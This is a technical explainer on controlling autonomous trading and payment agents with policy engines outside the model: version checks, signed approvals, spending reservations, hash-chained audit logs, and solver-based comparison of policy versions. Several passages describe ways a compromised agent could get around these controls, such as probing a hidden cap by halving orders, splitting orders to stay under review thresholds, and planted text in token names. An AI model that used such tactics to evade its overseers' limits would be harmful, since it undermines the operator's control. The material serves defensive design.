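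To guard against all three, a policy engine should refuse any version numbered lower than its current one, raise an alarm if it can't confirm that its version is still in force, and load rules and lists as a single unit. If it loaded them separately, it might apply version 12's caps with version 13's approved assets, a combination that nobody had reviewed.

The version in the proposal is still useful as information. If many proposals name version 12 after version 13 takes effect, the agent is probably working from old instructions.

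### When the version changes before the trade

Suppose the model prepares the $20,000 order under version 12, and version 13 then cuts the order cap to $15,000. The operator could handle the proposal in several ways:

| Treatment | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Apply version 12 | allowed | anyone can keep using old rules |
| Apply version 13 | refused as too large | the model may have planned around old rules |
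| Return the proposal unchecked because it names version 12 | the model writes a new one | delays proposals that both versions would allow |

*Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested what happens when a policy reverses after an agent has read it. Agents that acted on their saved copy of the policy took 120 wrong actions in 240 trials and carried out none of the 120 actions that the new policy allowed. Rejecting proposals with an outdated policy version stopped the wrong actions, but the agents still carried out none of the allowed ones. When the agents reread the policy and wrote new proposals, they carried out all 120 allowed actions.

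The experiment reversed the policy, so every outdated proposal was wrong, but most changes to a trading policy would affect only a few proposals. The engine can therefore check every outdated proposal against version 13. If it refuses one, it can return the reasons and the new rules so that the model can try again. It should return a proposal unchecked only if version 13 changes the meaning of a field, such as the currency of the amount.

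The policy version can also change after the engine approves a trade but before the trade happens. Each approval should therefore record the policy version it was based on, and the enforcement point should send the proposal back to the engine if that version is no longer in force. In Fatmi's tests, none of 50,000 attempts to use an approval from an outdated policy succeeded. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026) and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also require a complete new check before an action with an outdated approval can proceed.

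Checking that the target of an action is unchanged does not replace this check. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives the example of an agent with approval to update a support ticket. Someone then replaces the approval, but the ticket stays the same. A program that checked only the ticket would allow the update.

Waiting for a person's approval makes such changes more likely. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a budget of 10 credits, of which 9 are spent. Request A needs a person's approval, and while it waits, request B uses the last credit. If the system then carried out A based only on the approval, spending would reach 11. The engine must therefore check A again after the person approves it, even if the policy version has not changed.

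These checks can't recall an order that has already reached an exchange. When the operator tightens a policy, a separate program should therefore find and cancel open orders that the new version would not allow.

### Replaying a decision

Replay works if the policy engine is a pure function, which means that its result depends only on its inputs and that running it changes nothing else:

verdict = evaluate(proposal, facts, policy version)

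The engine returns "allow" every time it is given the recorded inputs for the example trade, but it returns "deny" with the $15,000 cap in version 13. The operator can make this comparison without contacting the exchange or running the model, and can test a proposed version on old decisions the same way.

Replay often breaks because the engine reads the current time or fetches data from the internet while it runs. For example, a price that was ten seconds old at the time of the trade is a year old when the decision is replayed a year later, so the engine rejects it. The decision time and any fetched data must therefore be among the recorded facts.

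*Decision Logs* describes how Open Policy Agent, a widely available policy engine, records its decisions. Each log entry can contain the input, the result, the policy version and the answers from functions whose results vary, such as web requests. But the software removes those answers if an entry is too large, and it discards whole entries if decisions arrive too quickly. Operators can also mask sensitive fields, which may make a decision impossible to replay.

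A financial agent needs a stricter arrangement, in which the engine saves the full record before the enforcement point acts. The delay from saving first can be small. In Fatmi's tests on one desktop-class computer, a typical decision took 2.24 milliseconds, including 0.71 milliseconds to save the record.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) replayed 7,500 harmless actions that its system had carried out, and every result matched. This shows that the records contained the necessary inputs, but not that replay would still work years later, after several engine upgrades. An operator should therefore keep old builds and regularly replay a sample of old decisions.

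Replay can't show whether the model would make the same proposal again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) works around this by storing each model response under a hash of the request. When an investigator reruns the agent, the software returns the stored response instead of calling the model. This reconstructs what the agent did but doesn't explain why the model proposed it.

### What a hash-chained log proves

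Replay is convincing only if nobody has altered the records. A hash-chained log makes alterations easier to detect by including each record's hash in the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, uses this formula:

hash of record *n* = SHA-256(hash of record *n* − 1, *n*, contents of record *n*)

If someone changes the amount in record 40 of 100, the record no longer matches its hash, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the change. To hide it, the attacker would have to recalculate every hash from 40 to 100, which is easy for anyone who can rewrite the whole log. But that would change the final hash, and anyone with a copy of the original final hash would notice.

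Somebody outside the system must therefore hold a copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* suggests storing it where nobody can overwrite it or publishing it in a public log. If the operator does this once an hour, an attacker could still remove or rewrite up to the last hour of records.

Without an outside copy, a chain doesn't even reveal missing records at the end. If someone deletes records 91 to 100, the first 90 still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), a system that controls what AI assistants see during screen sharing, acknowledges that its check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one.

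A valid chain also doesn't prove that the records were accurate or complete. If a price feed was wrong, the log preserves the wrong price. If the agent traded through another route, the log may not include the trade. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes a similar point about records of AI training, which can be intact and repeatable without having come from the process that supposedly produced them. An operator can find unrecorded trades by comparing the log with the exchange's list of trades.

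Privacy rules may require a firm to erase some of the data. *aiAuthZ* can erase old inputs while keeping their hashes, so the chain remains valid. The firm can then still show that a decision happened and what the verdict was, but it can no longer replay the decision. It should therefore keep the inputs for as long as it could be legally required to explain the decision.

### Linking all the records of one decision

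A decision usually leaves records in several systems. The example trade involves a price feed, an exchange, the policy engine and the enforcement point, and an investigator has to find the entries that belong to the same decision.

In the credit deployment, the first version of the system logged each tool call but not the applicant's case number, so auditors couldn't trace a decision back to the policies and checks behind it. Guda and colleagues then required a case number on every tool call. This let auditors reconstruct any case, but the developers had to change and retest every existing tool. Including the proposal ID in every tool from the start takes less work.

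Guda and colleagues also give a procedure that collects all the records for a case and labels the case complete, incomplete or failed. They prove that it returns "complete" exactly when five conditions hold: every record has the right case number, the agent used only permitted tools, it used a current approved policy, the model received no personal data, and the records contain the full basis for the decision. Any other result sends the case to a person.

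The proof depends on five assumptions:

- Every tool call and every call to the model goes through the controls.
- The records include every field that the conditions test.
- The systems that supply permissions, policy status and privacy checks give correct answers.
- The software that removes personal data runs in a permitted location.
- Nobody can alter or delete the log.

The theorem depends heavily on these assumptions. The outdated policy shows why the third matters. If the store had still listed that policy as approved and in effect, the procedure would have labelled the cases complete, even though applicants were going through an unnecessary check. The theorem guarantees only that an investigator can reconstruct a decision, which may still be wrong.

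Guda and colleagues say the first assumption is the hardest to maintain, because a developer can bypass the controls by calling a tool directly. Their open-source code, *casebound*, lets others test this failure and several others, including an outdated policy and an altered log entry. It uses invented data and is separate from the system they deployed.

### Checking old records against rules that code can't apply

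Replay by code works only for rules written as code. A firm may later want to know whether its agent ever broke a rule written in ordinary language, such as a ban on contacting people the customer hadn't mentioned. A model could reread every old conversation for each new rule, but that is slow and expensive.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that requires less computation. One model reads each record of an agent's work and writes a short factual account, called a ledger, without being given the rules that will be checked later. When a new rule arrives, a second model checks compliance using only the ledger. The team tried this on 900 records from three agent tests, using Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model, for both jobs.

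The second model gave each ledger a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers measured how often a record that broke the rule scored higher than one that didn't, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. On four rules that required combining several facts, the model achieved 0.777 with the ledgers. With the full records, the same model achieved 0.706 and a larger model achieved 0.713. The ledgers did significantly better than full records on four of eight rule sets and about the same on the others.

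Checking eight rules in the longest records took about 50,000 tokens per record with a ledger and 240,000 without one. Checking a single rule took slightly more tokens with a ledger, because a model had to write the ledger first.

Even the better scores are much less certain than replay. They also depend on which model reads the ledger. With a different small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the score on the combined rules fell from 0.777 to 0.648. Ledgers worked poorly when the important evidence was buried in long tool outputs or in the wording of a message.

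Simple rules about amounts don't need a ledger. On a rule against spending more than $100 in total, the ledgers scored 0.965 against correct answers from a script that added up the payments. An operator can run the same kind of script on structured decision records and use ledgers to find cases where the wording matters. The operator should also keep the original conversations, because a later rule may depend on something the ledger left out.

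## Running the policy check outside the model

Replaying a decision repeats only the policy engine's calculation. In live trading, even if every verdict is correct, an agent could get approval for one trade and carry out another, or submit two orders at the same moment that are each within a cap but together exceed it. Preventing these problems takes several more steps before and after the calculation.

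### One evaluation from start to finish

When the example agent proposes to buy ether for 20,000 USDC, code outside the model does the following:

1. Validate the proposal's form. Every required field must be present, amounts must be positive, and there can be no unknown fields.
2. Fetch the trusted facts, such as balances and prices, from the sources named in the policy.
3. Select the policy version in force. If version 13 replaced version 12 while the facts were arriving, go back to step 2, because version 13 may name other sources.
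4. Evaluate every rule.
5. Reserve $20,000 of the daily spending cap so that no other order can use it.
6. Issue an approval for this exact transaction.
7. Execute the trade. The enforcement point compares the transaction with the approval, signs it and sends it.
8. Settle the reservation by recording what the agent spent and releasing the rest.

The Python library OpenPit follows a similar order. According to OpenPit's *Concepts*, quick checks such as rate limits run first, so a flood of bad orders never reaches the slower checks. If the main checks pass, the library returns a reservation and leaves sending the order to the developer's code.

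Each step can fail, and the right response is usually to refuse:

| Step that fails | Response |
|---|---|
| Validate the form | refuse and list the faulty fields |
| Fetch the facts | refuse a purchase, send a sale to a person |
| Select the version | refuse and alert the operator |
| Evaluate | refuse, whether a rule fails or the code crashes |
| Reserve | refuse |
| Issue the approval | release the reservation and refuse |
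| Execute | release the reservation only once the trade can no longer happen |
| Settle | keep the full amount reserved until a program has checked the exchange's records |

Refusal is the default because nobody can list every failure in advance. If an unexpected error let a trade through, an attacker could get past the policy by causing errors, for example by overloading a price feed. However, refusing by default means the same attacker can stop the agent from trading. Commercial services also refuse by default. For example, Ripple, which sells software for holding digital assets, makes new wallets deposit-only until someone creates a limit policy for the asset.

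The approval in step 6 should contain a hash of the whole transaction, including the recipient, the minimum output and the deadline. The enforcement point hashes the transaction it is about to sign and refuses if the two hashes differ. Without this check, the agent could get approval to buy ether and then send the 20,000 USDC to an attacker. The engine should also sign the approval, so the agent can't forge one, and the enforcement point should accept each approval only once.

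Approving a click on a web page would be a much weaker check. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), which studies agents that operate browsers, describes how a page can change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks, so that the same click does something else.

### Two orders at the same moment

Suppose the agent has spent $170,000 of its $200,000 daily cap and submits two $20,000 proposals at once. The engine checks both before either has executed. Each alone would bring the total to $190,000, so both pass and execute, bringing the total to $210,000.

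A reservation prevents this if it counts against the cap immediately. The engine allows an order of *a* dollars only if:

spent + reserved + *a* ≤ $200,000

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either order | $170,000 | $0 | |
| Engine checks order A | $170,000 | $20,000 | allowed, total $190,000 |
| Engine checks order B | $170,000 | $20,000 | refused, since the total would be $210,000 |
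| Order A executes | $190,000 | $0 | |

If the exchange rejects order A, the engine releases the $20,000 and the agent can propose order B again.

Banks work the same way. At Increase, which provides bank accounts to software companies, a customer with $500 who starts a $100 transfer can then move only the other $400, even though the $100 has not left the account yet.

Some databases have reservations built in. *Two-Phase Transfers*, from the documentation for the financial transaction database TigerBeetle, gives the example of an account that has received 100 and spent 70. If a program tries to reserve another 50, the database immediately rejects the request. An operator could represent the daily cap as an account with a $200,000 balance and return each amount 24 hours after the agent spends it.

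All copies of the engine must share one total. If eight servers each kept their own, together they could approve up to $1.6 million a day. The total must also survive a restart. OpenPit works in memory, so its operator has to save the reservations somewhere else.

Releasing a reservation too early brings back the original problem, because the agent could use the same allowance twice. The sample code in OpenPit's *Engine lifecycle* releases the reservation whenever sending an order raises an error. That is correct if the order was never sent, but a lost connection can raise an error after the exchange has accepted the order. The code should treat a missing answer as "unknown" and keep the reservation until the exchange confirms the outcome or the order expires.

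TigerBeetle can release a reservation automatically after a set time. This is useful if a program crashes, but that time must be longer than the order's deadline.

### Prices that move between check and execution

A reservation fixes the agent's allowance, but the market can still move. Security researchers use the term "time of check to time of use" for the general problem of something changing after a program checks it but before the program acts on it.

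Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this problem in 66 tasks for agents in simulated banks, offices and travel services. In 56 of them, the agent relied on something it had read earlier that could have changed since. Merging the read and the later action into one tool call cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to process the result before requesting the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers dedicated to this problem in agents.

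In the eight steps, the model does nothing between the check and the trade, but the delay between them can still be long if a person has to approve the trade or the transaction waits in a blockchain queue. The enforcement point should therefore fetch the reference price again just before signing. In the example trade, the worst permitted price is about $2,525 per ether, 1.0% above the reference price of $2,500. If the reference price has fallen below about $2,488 by then, the worst permitted price is more than 1.5% above it, and the enforcement point should refuse to sign.

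After signing, only the transaction's own minimum output and deadline still protect the agent.

Price changes also affect how much to reserve. If an order states a quantity, the engine should reserve the most it could cost. An order for 8 ether at up to $2,525 reserves $20,200. If the agent pays $2,510 per ether, it spends $20,080, and settlement releases the other $120.

Increasing the amount reserved for a payment requires a new policy check. Column's *Book Transfers and Holds*, the documentation for a bank's software interface, describes a hotel that reserves $100 on a guest's card, raises the reservation to $300 and then charges $250. If an agent could raise a reservation without checking with the engine again, it could get $100 approved and spend $300.

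### Where to enforce the limits

An operator can put the enforcement point in several places:

| Place | Who can change the limits | Information available for the check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | the operator's administrators | caller's identity and the tool's arguments | one more software check per call |
| Broker | the broker | orders and holdings at that broker | a short check before each order |
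| Custody or signing service | approvers chosen by the operator | asset, amount, accounts and earlier transfers | a signing request, plus any human approval |
| Smart contract | holder of the administrator key, or nobody | blockchain data at the moment of execution | no separate step, but higher network fees |
| Payment mandate | the user, by signing a new one | payee, amount and contents of a purchase | one approval by the user, then signature checks |

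Fatmi's tests showed that checking the rules takes only milliseconds. People and blockchains cause much longer delays. Ethereum, for example, adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds.

#### Tool gateways

A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tools. Amazon's version, AgentCore Policy, became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It blocks every tool call that no rule permits, but it covers only calls that go through the gateway.

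According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, rules can use essentially only the caller's identity and the arguments of the current tool call. That is enough to enforce the $50,000 order cap but not the daily cap, which needs a running total, or the 20% concentration cap, which needs the portfolio's balances.

The arguments also come from the model. If the tool accepted a field called "order value" but traded according to a separate quantity field, the model could report a low value and buy a large quantity, so the rule should test the number the tool acts on. The caller's identity, however, comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter.

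AgentCore rules can also include a model's judgement. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that Amazon's content filters can score a request from 0 to 1, and that the rule compares this score with a threshold. This may catch some attacks, but the score can be wrong, so it should be used only as an additional reason to refuse a request.

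#### Brokers and custody services

A broker can refuse an order regardless of what the agent's software does. But a broker sets its limits to protect itself and the market, so they may be far too loose for one customer. Merrill Lynch's limit of 5 million shares would not have protected the example portfolio.

Fireblocks provides companies with a custody service, which holds the keys that sign blockchain transactions. It also offers a payment agent that never holds a private key and has no spending limit of its own. Each customer's rules, held at Fireblocks, cap individual payments and the total over a period, restrict the recipients and require a person to approve large payments. These rules apply even if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent, and changing them can require two approvers.

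Fireblocks can block transfers based on a running total. An example rule in *Configure Policies* blocks them once they add up to $15,000 within 12 hours. In the rule's description, "further transactions" fail after the total reaches the limit, so it is unclear whether the transfer that crosses the limit also fails. An operator should test this with a transfer that would take the total just over the limit.

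The order of the rules matters too. According to Fireblocks' *How Policies work*, the service applies the first rule that matches a transaction and ignores the rest. Suppose one rule requires one approval above $1 million and another requires two approvals above $10 million. If the $1 million rule comes first, a $20 million transfer needs only one approval. If a rule that allows small transfers comes before a daily cap, the service never checks small transfers against the cap. A final rule blocks any transaction that no other rule matches.

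The rule fields in *Configure Policies* cover assets, amounts, accounts and time periods, but not the price obtained in a trade, so the operator still needs a separate policy engine for version 12's price rules. The custody service then acts as a second check on amounts and recipients.

#### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. If the agent's tokens belong to a contract with a built-in spending cap, every transfer has to pass the contract's check. The check happens when the transfer executes, so nothing can change between the check and the transfer.

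The contract can read only what is on the blockchain. It can read its own token balance, but not the result of a customer's identity check unless someone publishes it there. Changing a limit is also harder. A mistake in the code may be permanent if nobody holds an administrator key, but if such a key exists, anyone who steals it can remove the limit.

#### Payment mandates signed by the user

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by agents. Google started it and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. Version 0.2 lets an agent pay while the user is away. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates that version to April 28, 2026.

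AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code, not a language model, to check an agent's purchases and payments. The user first signs an "open mandate", which might allow up to $200 for one pair of shoes from a named shop. When the agent later finds the shoes, it uses its own key to sign a "closed mandate" for that purchase. A hash ties the closed mandate to the shop's signed description of the order. The shop checks the purchase against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment.

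The simultaneous-order problem is less well solved. An agent could use one open mandate to sign closed mandates for two shops at the same time, and neither shop would know about the other. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells the shopping agent not to do this, but says only that the companies that process the payments "MAY" reject the second mandate, so the agent is partly responsible for enforcing its own limit. It would be safer if the company that supplies the payment details reserved the money when it received the first mandate and always refused the second.

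The same documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example, apparently in dollars. A developer who followed the example could set a limit that is wrong by a factor of 100.

### Ways to write the rules

The order cap looks similar in each of the main options:

```
Python:  if spend_usd > 50000: deny("order too large")

Cedar:   permit (principal, action, resource)
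         when { context.input.spend_usd <= 50000 };

Rego:    allow if input.spend_usd <= 50000

Lean:    example : 20000 ≤ 50000 := by decide
```

Plain code, such as Python, can express any rule and needs no new tools. But it can also run forever, crash or change data, and another program can't easily work out what a large set of rules written this way allows.

AgentCore uses Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. Cedar has no loops and can't store anything between requests, so checks finish quickly. These restrictions also let software analyse the rules mathematically. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a refund rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". A customer can have only one tier, so the analysis reports that the rule can never allow a refund. In Cedar, a rule that forbids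 an action always overrides one that permits it, which avoids the ordering mistakes possible in Fireblocks.

Rego is the policy language of Open Policy Agent. Its rules can search lists, combine data from several files and make web requests. This makes Rego more flexible than Cedar but harder to analyse.

If a proposal has no `spend_usd` field, both Cedar and Rego skip a rule that compares it with $50,000. Skipping a rule that forbids large orders can let the order through, while skipping one that permits small orders leaves the order without permission, so the engine refuses it. Operators should therefore write spending caps as conditions for permission.

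No policy language prevents mistakes in translating a requirement into a rule. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its Cedar rule allows only amounts below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but the opposite one would allow a refund over the limit. Mathematical analysis can't find the error, because both versions are consistent rules. Testing the rule with refunds of $499, $500 and $501 would reveal it.

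Whichever language the operator chooses, the running totals and reservations belong in a database. The engine can pass the current total to the rule as a fact, as long as nothing else can change the total before the engine makes the reservation.

### The Lean-Agent Protocol

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts only complete proofs. The last line of the comparison above requires a proof in Lean that 20,000 is at most 50,000. No proof exists for an order of 60,000, so Lean would reject it.

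Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which uses Lean to check trades proposed by financial agents. Compliance staff write rules in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the day's available capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic AI, translates the rules into Lean. A trade goes ahead only if Lean's kernel accepts a proof that it follows every rule.

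The paper presents a design and links to code and a demonstration, but it reports no experiments:

| Claim | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Code can block any trade without a valid proof | follows from the design, if the agent has no other route |
| A check takes about 5 microseconds | comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, not from this system |
| A model can translate financial rules accurately | no measurement; the first phase of the plan would provide one |
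| The design prevents all regulatory violations | no evidence |

The speed figure is less relevant than it looks, because Amazon timed how long its Lean model of Cedar took to evaluate test requests, which did not involve checking a new proof for each one. Checking a proof about two numbers may well be fast too, but Rashie did not measure it.

Translation is the weakest part, as Rashie acknowledges. If the model turned "10% of available capital" into "10% of total capital", the kernel would correctly prove that trades follow the wrong rule. Rashie suggests a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol, which would help with ambiguous words but not with a wrong number or a missing exception.

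Rashie also argues that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, would contain the damage if an attacker got a malicious rule accepted. A sandbox can stop code from reading other files, but it can't contain an approved trade, which is meant to reach the exchange.

A proof adds little for a rule like the order cap, because an ordinary comparison gives the same answer from the same facts. Proofs are more useful for statements about every possible case. Rashie notes that Amazon used Lean to prove that a forbidding rule in Cedar always overrides a permitting one. An operator could similarly try to prove that no sequence of orders, however they overlap, can take approved spending above the daily cap, since tests can cover only some sequences.

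### What to tell the agent

An agent that is given its limits can plan within them. If it is told that only $30,000 of the daily cap remains, it can propose a $30,000 order and avoid several refusals. Giving it the reasons for refusals helps in the same way. In *Deny Without Disabling*, agents carried out newly allowed actions only after rereading the policy.

Hiding a cap from the model gives little protection, because the verdicts reveal it. This weakens the usual objection to telling the model its limits, which is that an attacker who controls the model would learn them too. An attacker could locate the $50,000 cap to within $1,000 in 11 attempts by starting with a $1,000,000 order and halving the remaining range each time. The four orders that passed would total about $177,000, which is within the daily cap. A limit on the number of refused proposals would slow the search and would also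 catch a confused agent that keeps repeating the same order.

A refusal should list every rule the proposal broke, so that the agent can fix all the violations at once. OpenPit also marks whether a refusal concerns one order or the whole account. The agent can correct an order that is too large, but it should stop trading if the account is blocked. The message should contain only fixed text and numbers. If it repeated a token's name, a stranger could use the name to give the model instructions.

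Some reasons for a policy decision should be hidden from the customer. If a bank's agent says that a payment matched a fraud pattern, a criminal can change the next payment to avoid it. Many countries also prohibit banks from revealing that they have reported a customer for suspected money laundering. In these cases, the engine can tell the agent only that the payment needs review and keep the real reason in the decision record.

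An agent that knows a limit can also more easily split an order to stay under it. For example, it can propose two orders of $30,000 each instead of one for $60,000. This is acceptable if the order cap exists to catch typing errors, but not if orders above $50,000 need a person's approval. A threshold for human review should therefore apply to the total of related orders over a period.

AgentCore also removes tools from the agent's list if the agent could never use them, which prevents wasted attempts. Hiding tools isn't a security barrier, because planted text could still reveal a hidden tool's name to the model, but the gateway would refuse the call.

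### Harm within the limits and false facts

Even a perfect check allows every harmful action that the rules permit. An attacker who controls the example agent could make it overpay by about $3,000 a day, as calculated earlier. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the loss would be about $90,000, or about 4.5% of the portfolio, and every decision record would correctly read "allow". AP2 has the same weakness. An attacker could get a shopping agent to buy a poor product from a permitted shop, and the user's conditions would limit only the price.

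Lower caps reduce this kind of loss but also stop more good trades. A different kind of check, such as a weekly comparison of the prices the agent paid with market prices, may find the loss sooner, because a small loss on every trade is easier to see in the total than in any one order.

The check can also allow a bad trade if the facts it uses are wrong. Suppose the reference price feed reports $5,000 per ether when the market price is $2,500. Version 12 would then allow a purchase at up to $5,075. If an approved pool quoted that price, 20,000 USDC would buy about 3.94 ether, worth about $9,850. Requiring a proof in Lean would not prevent the trade, because the proof would start from the same false price. Signed facts can mislead too. A login token shows which customer's account is making a request, but the person using the token may have stolen it.

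Limiting the balance of the agent's account requires no prices or identity checks. Fireblocks advises companies to keep only a small working budget in the account and refill it on a schedule, because the agent can't spend more than the account holds. If the example agent could reach only $200,000 of the portfolio, the other $1,800,000 would be safe until the next refill, even if every fact used in the policy check were wrong.

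## Testing a policy change before it takes effect

Suppose the operator drafts a version 13 that raises the order cap from $50,000 to $60,000 and cuts the daily cap from $200,000 to $150,000. Version 13 would limit daily spending more strictly, but it would also allow a $55,000 order, which version 12 refuses. Before anyone decides whether to approve version 13, the operator should find out which proposals would get a different verdict.

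### When a change counts as a loosening

A change is a loosening if the new version allows at least one proposal, with some set of facts, that the old version does not:

evaluate(proposal, facts, new version) = allow

evaluate(proposal, facts, old version) ≠ allow

One such case is enough, no matter how many other proposals the new version refuses.

The two caps divide all orders into four groups. In the table, the total covers the past 24 hours, including the order itself. The table assumes that the order passes every other rule.

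| Order size | Total | Version 12 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to $50,000 | up to $150,000 | allow | allow |
| up to $50,000 | $150,001 to $200,000 | allow | deny |
| $50,001 to $60,000 | up to $150,000 | deny | allow |
| any other combination | | deny | deny |

The third row makes version 13 a loosening. It applies only when the agent has spent less than $100,000 in the past 24 hours.

A loosening isn't always more dangerous. An attacker in control of the agent could make it overpay by about $2,200 a day under version 13, compared with about $3,000 under version 12. But version 13 would let through a $5,500 order with an extra zero. The definition of a loosening identifies changes that give the agent new permissions so that somebody reviews them, but it doesn't determine which of these risks matters more.

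The definition also covers a change that lets the agent do alone what used to need a person's approval. It doesn't cover a change from "deny" to "send to a person", but the operator should review that just as carefully, because a person could then approve actions that the policy used to block.

### How a solver searches for a counterexample

Trying every case is impractical. Orders of up to $60,000 and past spending of up to $200,000 give 12 billion combinations in whole dollars, even without counting prices and balances. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver avoids trying each one by working with whole ranges of values at once. It takes a set of conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or proves that no such values exist.

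Let *a* be the order and *S* the amount already spent. Leaving out the rules that stay the same, the two versions become:

version 12 allows: *a* ≤ 50,000 and *S* + *a* ≤ 200,000

version 13 allows: *a* ≤ 60,000 and *S* + *a* ≤ 150,000

The solver looks for values that satisfy version 13 and violate version 12. An order can violate version 12 by breaking either cap, so there are two possibilities:

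- **The order breaks the old order cap.** Then *a* is above 50,000 and at most 60,000, and *S* + *a* is at most 150,000. The values *a* = 55,000 and *S* = 0 fit, so the solver returns them as a counterexample.
- **The order breaks the old daily cap.** Then *S* + *a* is above 200,000 and also at most 150,000, which is impossible.

If version 13 had kept the $50,000 order cap, both possibilities would have been contradictory. The solver would have proved that the change does not loosen the policy for any combination of order and past spending.

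A similar query can check that an edit changed only what the operator intended. According to the table, the versions should agree on every order of up to $50,000 that keeps the total within $150,000. If the solver finds one on which they disagree, the edit contains a mistake.

### Tools that compare policies

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool that lists the requests whose verdict changes between two versions of a policy. Margrave turns each version into a diagram of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user is a student, with a verdict at the end of each path. It then merges the two diagrams into one, in which each path ends in a pair of verdicts, such as "deny, then permit".

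In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and mistakenly gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave found eight kinds of request that only the new version permitted, and four of them involved final grades. An administrator would probably notice this, since the change should not have affected final grades. The analysis did not require anyone to write down in advance what the policy was supposed to guarantee.

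Margrave's yes-or-no questions suit a list of approved assets better than a dollar cap. Amazon's Zelkova uses SMT solvers and can also compare numbers. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* reports that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions about real policies within 160 milliseconds each.

Zelkova can also compare a policy with an outer boundary, which is written as another policy. An operator could use the same method to require that no version allow an order above $100,000. This would catch a limit mistyped as $600,000 instead of $60,000, even if everyone expected version 13 to be less strict.

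Amazon sells a check of this kind to its cloud customers. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* explains that someone editing an access policy can click "Check for new access", and the editor highlights any statement that grants more than the existing version. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests approving conforming changes automatically and inspecting the others more closely. Because these policies control access to cloud resources, the check could protect permissions such as who may edit the agent's policy or use the signing key, but not the agent's trading limits.

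Cedar, the rule language that Amazon's tool gateway uses, has a free comparison tool. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four possible results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | both versions allow the same requests |
| More permissive | the new version allows everything the old one did, and more |
| Less permissive | the new version allows only part of what the old one did |
| Incomparable | each version allows something the other refuses |

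Version 13 is "incomparable" with version 12. An approval process that looked only for "more permissive" would therefore miss it.

The tool is most useful when the effect of a change is hard to see. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An editor adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though an extra condition looks stricter.

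The tool can also reveal when a change accidentally makes a policy stricter. In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing app into three that seem equivalent. The comparison shows that the new rules are less permissive, because a new ban on viewing private photos also applies to their owners.

AWS has proved that Cedar's translation into formulas is correct, so the check reports every loosening and raises no false alarms. However, the proof covers a mathematical model of Cedar, and the engine that makes live decisions is separate code. *Cedar* (2024) describes how the language's developers give both the same random policies and requests and compare the answers. This testing helped them find nearly two dozen bugs. An operator whose engine is written in Python would have to write the formulas by hand, and should test them against the engine in the same way.

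*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) mentions another kind of tool, Quacky, which measures how much a policy permits by counting the requests it allows. By that measure, version 13 allows about 18% fewer combinations of order size and past spending than version 12. The count shows roughly how large a change is, but it can fall even when the new version allows some requests that the old one refused.

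### Where solvers fall short

**Running totals.** A solver normally examines one decision at a time and treats the amount already spent as a given number. Suppose an operator changes the daily total to reset at midnight, which lets the agent spend its full allowance just before midnight and again just after. Code outside the rule calculates the total, so the rule is still *S* + *a* ≤ 200,000 and the solver finds no change. To detect that the limit is now looser, the operator would have to model a sequence of orders and the code that adds them up.

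**Arithmetic.** The language that Zelkova analyses has comparisons but no arithmetic, so it can't even express *S* + *a*. Other solvers handle addition easily but can struggle to multiply two unknowns, as version 12's price rule requires:

*a* ≤ 1.015 × reference price × minimum output

If a solver runs out of time on such a rule, Zelkova returns "unknown", which an operator should treat as a possible loosening. Cedar's whole numbers are limited to 64 bits, so they can't hold even 10 ether in ether's smallest unit.

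If version 13 takes its reference price from a different outside source, the formula stays the same, so the solver can't detect whether the new source is slower or easier to manipulate.

Comparing two versions of a policy tells the operator little when the new version changes the logic completely. Suppose it replaces a $50,000 order cap with a cap of 1% of an asset's daily trading volume. Some large orders now pass and some small ones fail, so the comparison tool reports "incomparable" and gives a counterexample, which the operator already expected. Fisler and colleagues designed their comparison for versions that are fairly similar. Incomplete drafts are also a problem because existing tools can't verify anything until the policy is fully specified, according to *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026).

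Most of these gaps concern how the policy behaves in a running system, so the operator also needs to run the new version.

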